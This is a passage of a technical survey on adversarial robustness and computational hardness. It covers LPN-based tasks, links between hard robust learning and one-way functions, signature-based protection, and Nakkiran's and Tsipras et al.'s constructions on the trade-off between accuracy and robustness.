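The share of flipped bits in this task is of order 1/√n, far below the constant noise rates that cryptographers often assume. The problem becomes easy at rates below about log n/n. At rates near 1/√n, however, the best known algorithms are still far from polynomial time, and *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the hardness assumption as widely believed.

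The task is hard only for very long inputs. A learner can search for the sparse checks by repeating Gaussian elimination on random sets of 2n positions. Each round finds every sparse check that has exactly one of its t positions in the chosen set. For n = 10,000, t is only 31, and each round finds about 14 of the 10,000 sparse checks, so the learner soon has enough for a reliable vote. For n = 1,000,000, t is 331, and the expected number found per round is about 10^(−33). Between these two input lengths, the tolerated share of flipped bits falls from one in 800 to one in 8,000.

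### Tolerances of order √m and m

Even with the trapdoor, the classifier for the codeword task withstands only about √(m/8) flips, while a classifier with unlimited computing time withstands a number proportional to m. A volume argument like the one for generators shows that codewords and flipped codewords of the planted code differ in at least about 1.7% of their positions. With unlimited time, a classifier can search for the nearest codeword or flipped codeword, so it is right after flips in up to about 0.85% of positions. For m = 8,000,000, that is about 68,000 flips, compared with 1,000 for the classifier with the trapdoor.

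| | Blum–Blum–Shub task, without a code | Pseudorandom function in a code | Codewords against flipped codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Quadratic residuosity | One-way functions exist | LPN at noise rates near 1/√n |
| Clean inputs are easy because of | An added label bit | An added label bit | Linear algebra |
| Flips tolerated by an efficient classifier with the secret | Any constant number | m/8 | √(m/8) |
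| Flips tolerated by an unlimited classifier | Close to m/4 | At least m/8 | At least about 0.0085m |
| Can a learner generate fresh examples of both classes? | No | No | Yes |

The gap arises because the code in the codeword task is nearly random. Guruswami and Indyk designed their codes to be easy to decode, whereas the codeword task needs a code that is hard to decode without the trapdoor. Degwekar and colleagues found a similar gap in a version that replaces bits with whole numbers modulo q, and LPN with learning with errors. In that version, the classifier with the trapdoor tolerates changes of up to q/(4m) in every coordinate, and the classifier with unlimited computation tolerates changes of order q.

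At noise levels of order m, even a trapdoor may not help. Degwekar and colleagues consider a code with only 2^n codewords of length 8n, which lie much farther apart, so a classifier with unlimited computing time can withstand flips in 10% of the positions. They assume that LPN at a constant noise rate stays hard even given a polynomial amount of advice about the code, computed in advance with unlimited time. Any efficient robust classifier for this code would be such advice. Under this stronger assumption, a classifier robust to that much noise exists but is hard to compute, although linear algebra still solves the task perfectly on clean inputs.

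## What a hard robust task would imply for cryptography

The previous section showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, some tasks have robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can learn. Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that under certain conditions any task whose robust classifier is hard to learn yields a one-way function, and therefore pseudorandom functions and secret-key encryption. If image classification were such a task, photographs could be used to build cryptographic tools. Degwekar and colleagues find this implausible, so they suspect that robust image classifiers can be learned.

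### From perturbed inputs to a one-way function

The theorem has two stated premises:

- Some classifier has an adversarial loss of at most 10% on each class.
- An efficient algorithm P perturbs inputs within the same budget, and every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60% of the perturbed inputs.

The proof also needs an efficient way to generate labelled inputs. It proceeds as follows.

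1. Draw random inputs from each class and apply P to them. Call the resulting distributions D₀′ and D₁′.
2. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90% of inputs from D₁′ and on at most 10% of inputs from D₀′. The total variation distance between the two is therefore at least 0.8.
3. If an efficient algorithm output 1 on D₁′ more often than on D₀′ by over 20 percentage points, it would classify more than 60% of perturbed inputs correctly. The premise about P rules this out.
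4. D₀′ and D₁′ are thus far apart statistically but hard to tell apart efficiently. By a known theorem, any such pair that an efficient algorithm can sample yields a one-way function.

The one-way function f in the last step is essentially the sampling procedure. It takes a label b and some random bits, uses the bits to draw an input from class b and run P on it, and outputs the result. Inverting f recovers a label. If D₀′ and D₁′ never overlapped, this label would always be right. If they overlap, with total variation distance α, a randomly chosen preimage has the right label with probability at least (1 + α²)/2. For α = 0.8 this is 82%, well above the permitted 60%. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that if one-way functions did not exist, efficient algorithms could find nearly random preimages of any efficiently computable function. So one-way functions must exist.

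A learner sees training examples but not the description of the task, so f must also pick the task at random and output a training set. Polynomially many examples are enough if polynomially many random bits specify the task, because the logarithm of the number of tasks is then polynomial and Bubeck and colleagues' theorem on finite families applies.

The proof uses the robust classifier only to show that the distributions are far apart, so this classifier may be slow. The proof depends more on being able to generate labelled inputs efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task that has no efficient robust classifier and needs no cryptographic assumption, because its labels come from an average-case hard function. This task does not yield a one-way function, since generating its labelled inputs can take exponential time. Efficient generation is at least plausible for photographs,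 because the object exists before the picture is taken.

### When the task also gives public-key encryption

The robust classifier resembles a decryption key. To send the bit b, a sender could draw an input from class b, apply P and transmit the result, which the recipient would decode with the robust classifier. With the constants above, the recipient reads at least 90% of bits correctly and an eavesdropper at most 60%, so the scheme is a weak form of encryption.

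Degwekar and colleagues name two further requirements for this scheme. The sender must be able to generate fresh inputs of both classes without knowing the robust classifier, and the recipient must be able to create a task together with its robust classifier. The task with codewords and flipped codewords meets both, and its hardness proof is the security proof of an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. The pseudorandom-function task fails the sender's requirement, because nobody can produce a new labelled input without the key. Natural tasks may fail the recipient's requirement, since they don't come with a robust classifier.

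### The optimistic reading and its limits

Degwekar and colleagues write that they would be very surprised if natural tasks such as image classification gave rise to public-key encryption, or even to one-way functions. They therefore suggest that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers have not discovered that algorithm yet. This is the last of the five explanations for fragile classifiers.

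The theorem alone does not justify this optimism. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, and a hard image task would be consistent with that belief. The optimism depends on the intuition that problems hard enough for cryptography rarely arise by chance. Degwekar and colleagues themselves weaken that intuition a little by noting that the problem of distinguishing noisy codewords from random strings arises naturally in other contexts.

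The theorem also requires P to be universal, meaning that one fixed algorithm must defeat every classifier an efficient learner could produce. Attacks on image networks usually compute the gradient of the network they target, so they perturb the same picture differently for different networks. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether one-way functions follow if P may query the classifier it attacks. In that case, for any time limit T, a single adversary can fool all classifiers that run within T, but it may need T² or T³ steps. A one-way function must be quick to compute but hard to invert, even for algorithms that run for much longer. It could therefore be possible to find adversarial images for every efficient classifier without getting any cryptography from them.

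Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied universal attacks with explicit limits on computation. Their attacker may send any inputs that look like ordinary data, not only small perturbations, and the defender may reject suspicious ones. They proved that if one attacker fools every defender with given resources, the task yields a pair of distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish. It is unclear whether this pair gives a pseudorandom generator, because sampling it requires access to the task's data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if a defence exists against an attacker with T steps of computation, about T² steps are enough to build one (10^18 for a billion-step attack).

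The optimistic reading also implies only that a polynomial-time learner exists. A learner that takes d^10 steps would qualify, but it would need more than 10^51 steps for a picture with d = 150,528 coordinates.

Today's training methods can also fail on a task that is not cryptographically hard. Suppose the pseudorandom-function task used the parity of a secret subset of the bits of x in place of F_k(x). A learner would have to learn the parity to withstand an adversary who erases the label bit, and statistical query learners, including gradient descent, need exponentially many queries to do so. But Gaussian elimination on the decoded training inputs recovers the subset quickly and gives a classifier that withstands m/8 flips. The optimists would be right here that an efficient algorithm exists, although it has little in common with training a neural network.

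Robust learning can be hard in a sense too weak for cryptography. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the hard-to-learn classes used in their reduction are believed not to be enough to construct one-way functions. A class is hard to learn if every efficient learner fails on some function and distribution, which may differ between learners. Cryptography needs one procedure that generates instances on which all efficient learners fail.

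### Hardness for natural distributions

Unlike Degwekar and colleagues, Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable consequence of limited computation. They think the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar hardness result holds for natural distributions. The question is difficult even to state, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

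Recent progress has come from algorithms for simple distributions. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gave an algorithm that returns a robust classifier competitive with the best linear classifier. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension for any fixed accuracy. The algorithm works for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and thin tails and include the Gaussian.

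*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended this to all robust classifiers on Gaussian data. A classifier counts as robust here if, for every r, a random input lies within ℓ2 distance r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr. For a chosen r, the paper's algorithm returns a classifier whose standard loss is within ε of the best in this class and for which the same probability is at most a constant times Kr. When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d^(K²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the statistical query lower bound for learning an accurate classifier from this class, so also requiring the output to be robust adds almost nothing to the running time.

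The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by comparing its value with a threshold. Earlier methods did this too, but could return fragile classifiers. Controlling fragility directly would require computing the polynomial's largest and smallest values within distance r of each input, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable, an idea that came from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They require Q to increase in a at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. For every y within distance r of x, the value Q(y, 0) then lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). The algorithm keeps this interval short on average, so it can limit what an adversary can do without having to search over perturbations itself. The full algorithm relaxes the requirement slightly and smooths the polynomial.

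This theorem supports the optimistic reading, but it is far from a practical method. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100 before logarithmic factors, and 900^100 is about 10^295. The theorem also does not apply to the hidden-subspace task, whose inputs are not Gaussian. Extending it to other strongly log-concave distributions depends on an unproved assumption about polynomial approximation. Even then, log-concave densities have a single peak, so they seem a poor description of pictures of many different objects.

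A class this broad requires some assumption about the data. Lange and colleagues point out that if the inputs are the codewords of an exponentially large error-correcting code, every possible labelling is robust, and a learner may need exponentially many examples. The unresolved problem is to find an assumption that holds for real images and makes robust learning either provably easy or provably hard.

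### Hardness that protects the classifier

Attackers have limited computing power too. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed tasks in which adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers almost never find them. The tasks use digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently sign a new message.

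Their main construction can be added to any classification task. For each input x, the data-generating process creates a fresh pair of keys, signs x, and attaches the signature and the public key, which is encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it applies the original classifier to x. Otherwise, it reports tampering, which counts as a failure for the attacker.

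An attacker who changes x must forge a new valid signature, which is infeasible. Substituting a different public key would take too many bit flips because of the code. Changing only the signature either leaves the classifier's answer the same or triggers the alarm. But an attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature for the altered x by exhaustive search.

Suppose the original classifier errs on 5% of clean inputs and on 95% when an adversary may flip 10 bits. Suppose also that the signature has 200 bits and the encoded key has 8,000, using a code that corrects 1,000 flips. An unlimited attacker can still cause a 95% error rate with at most 210 flips, while an efficient attacker with 1,000 flips can cause essentially no more than the original 5%.

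The construction can protect even a classifier that reads only an added label bit. Flipping that bit changes x and invalidates the signature, so efficient attackers gain almost nothing. However, no efficient learner can find a classifier for the task that withstands computationally unlimited attackers.

Some systems, such as one that must read a traffic sign immediately, cannot refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues designed a task without an alarm for this setting. Class 1 inputs carry n copies of a valid signature, class 0 inputs carry n copies of an invalid one, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker must damage all n copies, which exceeds the budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one forged copy, but producing it requires unlimited time. The adversarial loss is therefore about one half against unlimited attackers and negligible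 against efficient ones. Unlike the signature wrapper, this construction does not work for an arbitrary task.

Garg and colleagues also proved that this kind of protection requires computationally hard problems. Suppose an efficient learner produced the classifier, labelled inputs are easy to generate, and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. For a random input x with label y, one can write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some permitted perturbation of x makes the classifier output something other than y, so solving the formula means finding an adversarial example. With the success rates of 95% and 5% above, 95% of these formulas have solutions, but efficient algorithms solve at most about 5%. Combining many formulas widens the gap until almost every combined formula has a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one. Some NP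 problems must then be hard on average, which is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether one-way functions follow as well. The obstacle is that a one-way function provides a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions. In Degwekar and colleagues' proof, whoever generates a perturbed input knows its label, which is the solution, but in Garg and colleagues' setting, the person generating the formula does not know an adversarial example.

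It is also open whether classifiers for natural tasks can have such protection. Ordinary image networks lack it, since one gradient computation is often enough to fool them. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody had already ruled it out for inputs with independent coordinates, where efficient attackers can find adversarial examples by changing a vanishing share of them. This result does not apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

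## Nakkiran's first construction: accurate linear classifiers that are fragile

Under hypothesis C, a search limited to classifiers that are too simple can fail to find a robust one, even when data is plentiful and a fast robust classifier exists. Nakkiran's first construction is a task where this happens for linear classifiers. It requires no cryptography and no hard base task.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has n coordinates, each of which independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

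### Adding up weak evidence

A single coordinate predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sum of many coordinates predicts it very reliably. The product of a coordinate and the label averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. With n = 100,000, the sum of all coordinates, multiplied by the label, has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. The sign of the sum is wrong only when this product falls at least 6.3 standard deviations below its mean, which happens for about one in eight billion inputs.

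Random noise barely affects the classifier. Adding noise drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 to every coordinate raises the sum's standard deviation from 316 to 329, and the classifier still errs on fewer than one in a billion inputs. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by only 0.03 can move them all against the label. This lowers the sum's mean from 2,000 to −1,000, and the classifier misclassifies 99.92% of inputs.

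A slightly different classifier withstands far larger attacks. It rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up. The rounding undoes any change of less than 1 to a coordinate, so the classifier's adversarial loss at any budget below 1 equals its standard loss, about one in eight billion.

An adversary cannot erase the label signal in this task. Each coordinate carries almost no information about the label, and the fragility comes from adding up many of them. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, a raw coordinate is a useful feature because its average product with the label is 0.02, but it is non-robust because an adversary with any budget above 0.02 can make that average negative. Rounding the coordinate leaves its value unchanged on every clean input but makes it robust. Whether a feature is fragile here depends on how the classifier treats values that never occur in clean data.

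### Every linear classifier is fragile

Nakkiran proves that no choice of weights w₁, …, w_n, whatever their size or sign, makes a linear classifier robust.

1. The worst perturbation lowers the score, multiplied by the label, by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Call this sum W.
2. Before the attack, the mean of the score times the label is at most 0.02W. To be right under attack, the classifier therefore needs a score that exceeds its mean by at least (ε − 0.02)W.
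3. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, bounds the probability of this by exp(−(ε − 0.02)²W²/(2V)), where V is the sum of the squared weights.
4. W² is never smaller than V, so the adversarial loss is at least 1 − exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2).

Nakkiran's text mistakenly has 0.01 instead of 0.02 in these formulas. This affects the theorem's range, which Nakkiran gives as all budgets between 0.01 and 1, because the theorem needs a budget above 0.02. At a budget of 0.015, the adversary can cancel only three quarters of the sum's mean, so the plain sum becomes almost perfectly robust as n grows.

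The guaranteed loss does not depend on n, but it is small. It is 10.9% at a budget of 0.5 and 0.005% at 0.03, although the plain sum fails on 99.92% of inputs at the smaller budget. The bound is weak because it has to cover classifiers that put all their weight on one coordinate, for which W² equals V. No attack with a budget below 1 can change the sign of that coordinate, so such a classifier is wrong 49% of the time with or without an attack.

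The next table shows the range between these extremes. Each classifier adds up k coordinates with equal weight and ignores the rest. The adversary has a budget of 0.03. The figures use a normal approximation, and k is odd to avoid ties.

| Coordinates used (k) | Standard loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 33 | 45% | 45% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 62% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | 84% |
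| 99,999 | about 10^(−10) | 99.92% |

Among these equal-weight classifiers, the one with 33 coordinates has the lowest adversarial loss. Before an attack, a vote of 33 coordinates has a margin of at least 1. The adversary can shift the vote by only 0.99, so it cannot change the result. Beyond 33 coordinates, each gain in accuracy comes with a loss of robustness.

### The trade-off as an inequality

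Nakkiran turns this pattern into a theorem for classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. For every budget ε between 0.02 and 1 (again correcting the slip), there is a constant γ > 0, the same for all n, such that

adversarial loss + (standard loss)^γ ≥ 1.

With k weights equal to 1, both W and V equal k, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the accuracy under attack to exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The standard loss is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong. Both expressions shrink exponentially with k, and raising the second to the power

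γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

makes them equal. At a budget of 0.5, γ is about 0.16. A classifier with a standard loss of 1% must then have an adversarial loss of at least 52%, and one with a standard loss of one in a million must have at least 89%.

The inequality is weak at small budgets. For ε = 0.03, γ is about 0.00007, and the theorem guarantees only that the classifier in the last row of the table has an adversarial loss of at least 0.16%. The bound is loose because it estimates the standard loss using the probability that all 99,999 coordinates are wrong, which is about 10^(−30,980), whereas the sum's actual error rate is about 10^(−10). The Hoeffding step is much tighter and by itself gives an adversarial loss of at least 99.3%.

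The true trade-off is steeper. At a budget of 0.04, the adversary moves the mean of the sum from 0.02k to −0.02k, so the attacked sum is almost a mirror image of the clean one. For large k, the two losses then add up to about 1, as if γ were 1. But no γ above 0.944 can hold for every k, because both losses are 49% for the one-coordinate classifier.

### How much complexity robustness costs here

The robust classifier is only slightly more complex than the fragile one. A neural network can do the rounding with two hidden units per coordinate, or 200,000 units for n = 100,000. At small budgets, the classifier doesn't even need exact rounding and can instead replace each coordinate t by (3t − t³)/2 before adding. This function maps +1 and −1 to themselves and is flat at both points, so small changes there have almost no effect. With a budget of 0.03, the adversary can move the new sum by only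 about 70, compared with 3,000 for the original sum. The construction therefore separates linear classifiers from cubic ones, but not simple classifiers from complex ones more broadly. Nakkiran calls the example possibly unsatisfying for a similar reason, that rounding removes every perturbation of binary inputs, and gives a second construction in which no such shortcut exists.

Nakkiran's task is a special case of one that Schmidt and colleagues had studied in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, where each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. They had also proved that no linear classifier has a small adversarial loss at budgets above 3τ, which is 0.03 for τ = 0.01. They were studying how much training data robustness requires, while Nakkiran used the contrast between linear classifiers and rounding to explain why classifiers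 seem to have to choose between accuracy and robustness.

### A trade-off that binds every classifier

Nakkiran was responding to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which attributed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy to the data. In that paper's task, the first coordinate equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is of order 1/√d.

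Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The average of the weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from every weak coordinate when the label is +1 and add 0.06 when it is −1. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The first coordinate is robust, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, but it is right only 95% of the time.

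This applies to every classifier, however complex, because the attack makes common inputs of one class look exactly like rare inputs of the other. When an input has label +1 and its first coordinate is also +1, the attack gives its weak coordinates the distribution of class −1. The input is then indistinguishable from a clean input with label −1 whose first coordinate is wrong.

- A classifier with 99% standard accuracy errs on at most 1% of all clean inputs. Clean inputs with a wrong first coordinate make up 5% of the total, so it errs on at most a fifth of them.
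- It is therefore right on at least four fifths of these rare inputs, and wrong on at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same.
- Inputs with a correct first coordinate are 95% of the total, which gives at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% accuracy under attack. Counting errors on the remaining inputs does not raise this limit.

If the first coordinate is right with probability p, a classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. For p = 0.95 and a standard accuracy of 96%, this limit is 76%.

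Rounding each coordinate to its sign removes the effect of a small shift in Nakkiran's task but not in the Gaussian example. In the example, the sign of a weak coordinate agrees with the label 51.2% of the time, almost the same rate as in Nakkiran's task. But many of the Gaussian values lie close to zero, so a shift of 0.06 changes enough signs to lower the agreement to 48.8%. In Nakkiran's task, no value lies between −1 and +1, so the same shift changes no signs.

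### Telling the two sources apart

If the data forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, it limits every classifier, so a single classifier that is both accurate and robust refutes the trade-off. A drop in accuracy within one family of models is therefore not enough to establish it. A researcher has to show that permitted changes make inputs of different classes look alike, as Tsipras and colleagues do for their Gaussians.

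In their own experiments on MNIST, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and attacked them with a budget of 0.2. Ordinary training gave 98.4% accuracy on the training digits and 13.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 94.1% and 76.1%. The normally trained classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation, as the theory predicts. But a convolutional network that they trained adversarially at the same budget recognised all ten digits with 99.0% accuracy on new pictures and 92.9% under attack. A normally trained convolutional network reached 99.3% on new pictures without an attack. Most of the linear classifier's loss of accuracy therefore came from its being linear.

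The answer is less clear for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network from 92.2% to 79.6%, and the trained network was 41.9% accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on clean pictures and 75.3% accurate under attack at the same budget. The data therefore cannot have forced the earlier network's losses, but better training and more data may explain the improvement just as well as richer models do. The best ordinary model was 99.5% accurate on clean pictures, about six percentage points above the most robust one.

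Some of the remaining errors under attack seem to come from the data and the size of the perturbation allowed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 approaches a ceiling as networks and data sets grow, and that people also fail on many of the perturbed pictures that the best network gets wrong. A perturbation of 8/255 apparently changes some of these small pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

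In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested more directly for a trade-off in the data. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust at budget ε. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also found gaps of more than twice the usual budget in three other image collections, after removing a few duplicate or very noisy pictures from two of them. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

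The Gaussian task would pass the same test, which weakens this inference. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with d = 10,000, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because two independent inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of 10,000 coordinates. This distance is over 60 times the budget of 0.06 at which no accurate classifier is robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample do not guarantee that the underlying distributions are separated. They also note that the Gaussian classes overlap, but their measurement would not reveal the overlap.

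Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) placed no restriction on the classifier in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They proved that, for sufficiently regular data, the boundary of the best classifier under attack lies within a distance of order √ε of the boundary of the most accurate classifier, or of order ε if that second boundary is smooth. This supports Nakkiran's view that a rich enough class avoids much of the tradeoff. However, the result only bounds how far the boundary moves, and in high dimensions a small shift can change the labels of most inputs. They also describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as being about linear classifiers, although it covers every classifier.

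People can recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests that good robust classifiers exist, but not necessarily that they can be as accurate as the best models. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier would have to give up that extra accuracy.

### Hidden units that ignore small signals

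Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, gave an example that defeats a much larger class of simple models than linear ones. Each input combines about k of d perpendicular patterns, with k much smaller than √d. Each pattern present has a strength of magnitude between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the d strengths, with weights of magnitude about 1.

Suppose d is a million, k is 100, every weight is +1 or −1, and each pattern present has strength 0.1 or −0.1. The weighted sum is then typically about 1 in magnitude. An adversary can shift the sum by 3 by changing each of the million strengths by 0.000003, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 0.003. This fools the linear classifier that uses the correct weights. Allen-Zhu and Li state that no linear classifier withstands perturbations of order 1/√d.

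A network can filter out this attack with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Two units per pattern compute

ReLU(t − b) − ReLU(−t − b),

where t is the pattern's measured strength. The result is 0 whenever t lies between −b and b. With b = 0.05, the adversary's tiny changes to the 999,900 absent patterns disappear, and only changes to the 100 present ones still count. Changing the sum by 1 through those requires about 0.01 in each, an ℓ2 length of 0.1 instead of 0.001. In general, the network tolerates perturbations up to nearly order 1/√k.

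Polynomials of any fixed degree cannot approximate this flat region closely enough to be robust. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that these polynomials have an adversarial loss of about one half or more at ℓ∞ budgets far below those the network withstands, even when a linear classifier is perfect on clean data. The same holds for the neural tangent kernel, a simplified model of a network in which the hidden units behave as they did at random initialisation. A cubic polynomial was enough, however, to classify Nakkiran's task robustly at small budgets.

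The advantage depends on most patterns being absent from any one input. *Feature Purification* has experiments suggesting that this is partly true of images. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) calls this sparsity a key assumption and notes that if all patterns are always active, there is no need to separate them in the hidden units.

Even a sufficiently rich model class does not guarantee robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary gradient descent on their task produces a two-layer ReLU network that is almost perfectly accurate and almost completely fragile, even with unlimited data. Many of its hidden units detect one pattern plus a faint mixture of all the others. The mixture hardly affects clean inputs, which contain few patterns, but it responds strongly when an adversary changes all the patterns slightly at once. Adversarial training removes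 most of the mixture with only small changes to the weights, and the same network becomes robust.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for data that form well-separated clusters. Gradient-based training is biased towards two-layer networks that are accurate but fragile, even though robust two-layer networks also fit the data. The training method can therefore make a network fragile when the data and model class allow a robust one.

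## Nakkiran's second construction: robust classification in exponential time

In the tasks of the previous section, a robust classifier needs only a few more hidden units per coordinate than a fragile one. In Nakkiran's second construction, robust classification takes an exponential amount of computation. No training method can produce a fast robust classifier for this task, because none exists.

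The construction starts from a function g that turns n bits into one bit and that no fast algorithm predicts noticeably better than chance. To produce an example, draw n random bits z and compute g(z). The input is

x = (ε·g(z), z)

and the label is g(z). Here ε is both the size of the label signal and the adversary's ℓ∞ budget.

This is the label signal of Bubeck and colleagues, with g as the base task. A classifier that reads the first coordinate has zero standard loss, but once an adversary sets that coordinate to 0, any classifier must predict g(z) from z alone. The adversarial loss of any fast classifier is therefore at least the error rate of the best fast predictor of g. A classifier with unlimited time can achieve zero adversarial loss by ignoring the first coordinate, rounding the others to 0 or 1 to recover z, and computing g(z).

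Nakkiran's informal description allows any ε below 1, but the rounding step needs ε < 1/2. With a budget of 1/2, the adversary can change every coordinate of z to 1/2 and the first coordinate to 0. This makes all inputs identical, so no classifier can be robust, even with unlimited running time.

### Average-case hardness

Nakkiran defines the function g to be (s, δ)-average-case hard if every algorithm that runs in time s errs on a random input with probability at least δ. The algorithm may use randomness, and it may contain data prepared in advance for inputs of length n, such as the weights of a trained network. These data must count towards s, because otherwise an algorithm could store all 2^n values of g and look up the answer in about n steps. The usual solution is to treat algorithms as circuits with s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A circuit has to build any stored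 table out of gates, so the table counts towards s.

Most functions are hard in this sense. Suppose we choose g at random, by tossing a coin for each of the 2^n inputs.

1. Take one fixed circuit. Each of its answers matches g with probability 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is right on more than a share 1/2 + η of the inputs with probability at most exp(−2η²·2^n).
2. Each gate applies one of 16 possible operations to two signals, chosen from at most n + s. There are therefore at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits with s gates.
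3. The product of these two numbers limits the probability that any circuit of this size does so well.

For n = 4, there are 16 inputs, and a fixed circuit has a 3.8% chance of matching g on at least 12 of them. Among a few dozen circuits, one is likely to predict g fairly well by luck. For n = 10, there are 1,024 inputs, and the chance of matching g on at least three quarters of them is below 10^(−55). Since there are at most about 10^51 circuits with 13 gates, for almost every g, none of them does that well.

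For n = 40 and a million gates, there are at most about e^(30 million) circuits, while a fixed circuit is right on more than 51% of inputs with probability below e^(−219 million). So for nearly every g on 40 bits, every classifier with at most a million gates has an adversarial loss of at least 49%, although a single comparison classifies clean inputs perfectly.

For a random g and large n, no circuit with 2^(cn) gates beats chance by more than 2^(−c′n), for any positive constants c and c′ with c + 2c′ < 1. Nakkiran writes the time limit as 2^O(n), which also allows exponents larger than n. No function is hard to compute within those larger limits, because a table of its 2^n values always gives the right answer. For n = 40, the table takes up 137 gigabytes.

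### Coordinates that all look alike

In the simple version, the first coordinate takes only the values 0 and ε, so it stands out from the rest. Nakkiran's formal version removes this difference by making every coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. The input consists of 2n pairs of coordinates:

- n label pairs of the form (a, a + 2ε·g(z));
- n data pairs of the form (b, b + 0.5·zᵢ), one for each bit of z.

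The sums are modulo 1, so a number that passes 1 starts again from 0. Each pair has its own random a or b. Adding a fixed amount modulo 1 to a uniform number gives another uniform number, so only the differences within pairs, not any single coordinate, carry information about the label or z.

With ε = 0.05 and a = 0.30, the label pair is (0.30, 0.30) in class 0 and (0.30, 0.40) in class 1. The adversary does not change class-0 inputs. In class 1, it raises the first number by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05, which gives (0.35, 0.35). Every label pair in both classes is now two copies of a uniformly random number. To predict g(z), one can generate such pairs, add the data pairs for z, and run the classifier on the result. As before, a fast robust classifier would give a fast predictor of g.

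A data pair with b = 0.60 is (0.60, 0.60) if the bit is 0 and (0.60, 0.10) if it is 1. The adversary can move each number by up to 0.05, so it can change their difference by up to 0.10. A difference of 0 therefore stays within 0.10 of 0, and a difference of 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The robust classifier rounds each difference to the nearer of 0 and 0.5, which recovers every bit of z, and then computes g. This works as long as the largest change in the difference, 2ε, is less than 1/4, so the theorem requires ε < 1/8. The text of the proof gives a limit of 1/4, which doesn't account for both numbers in a pair moving.

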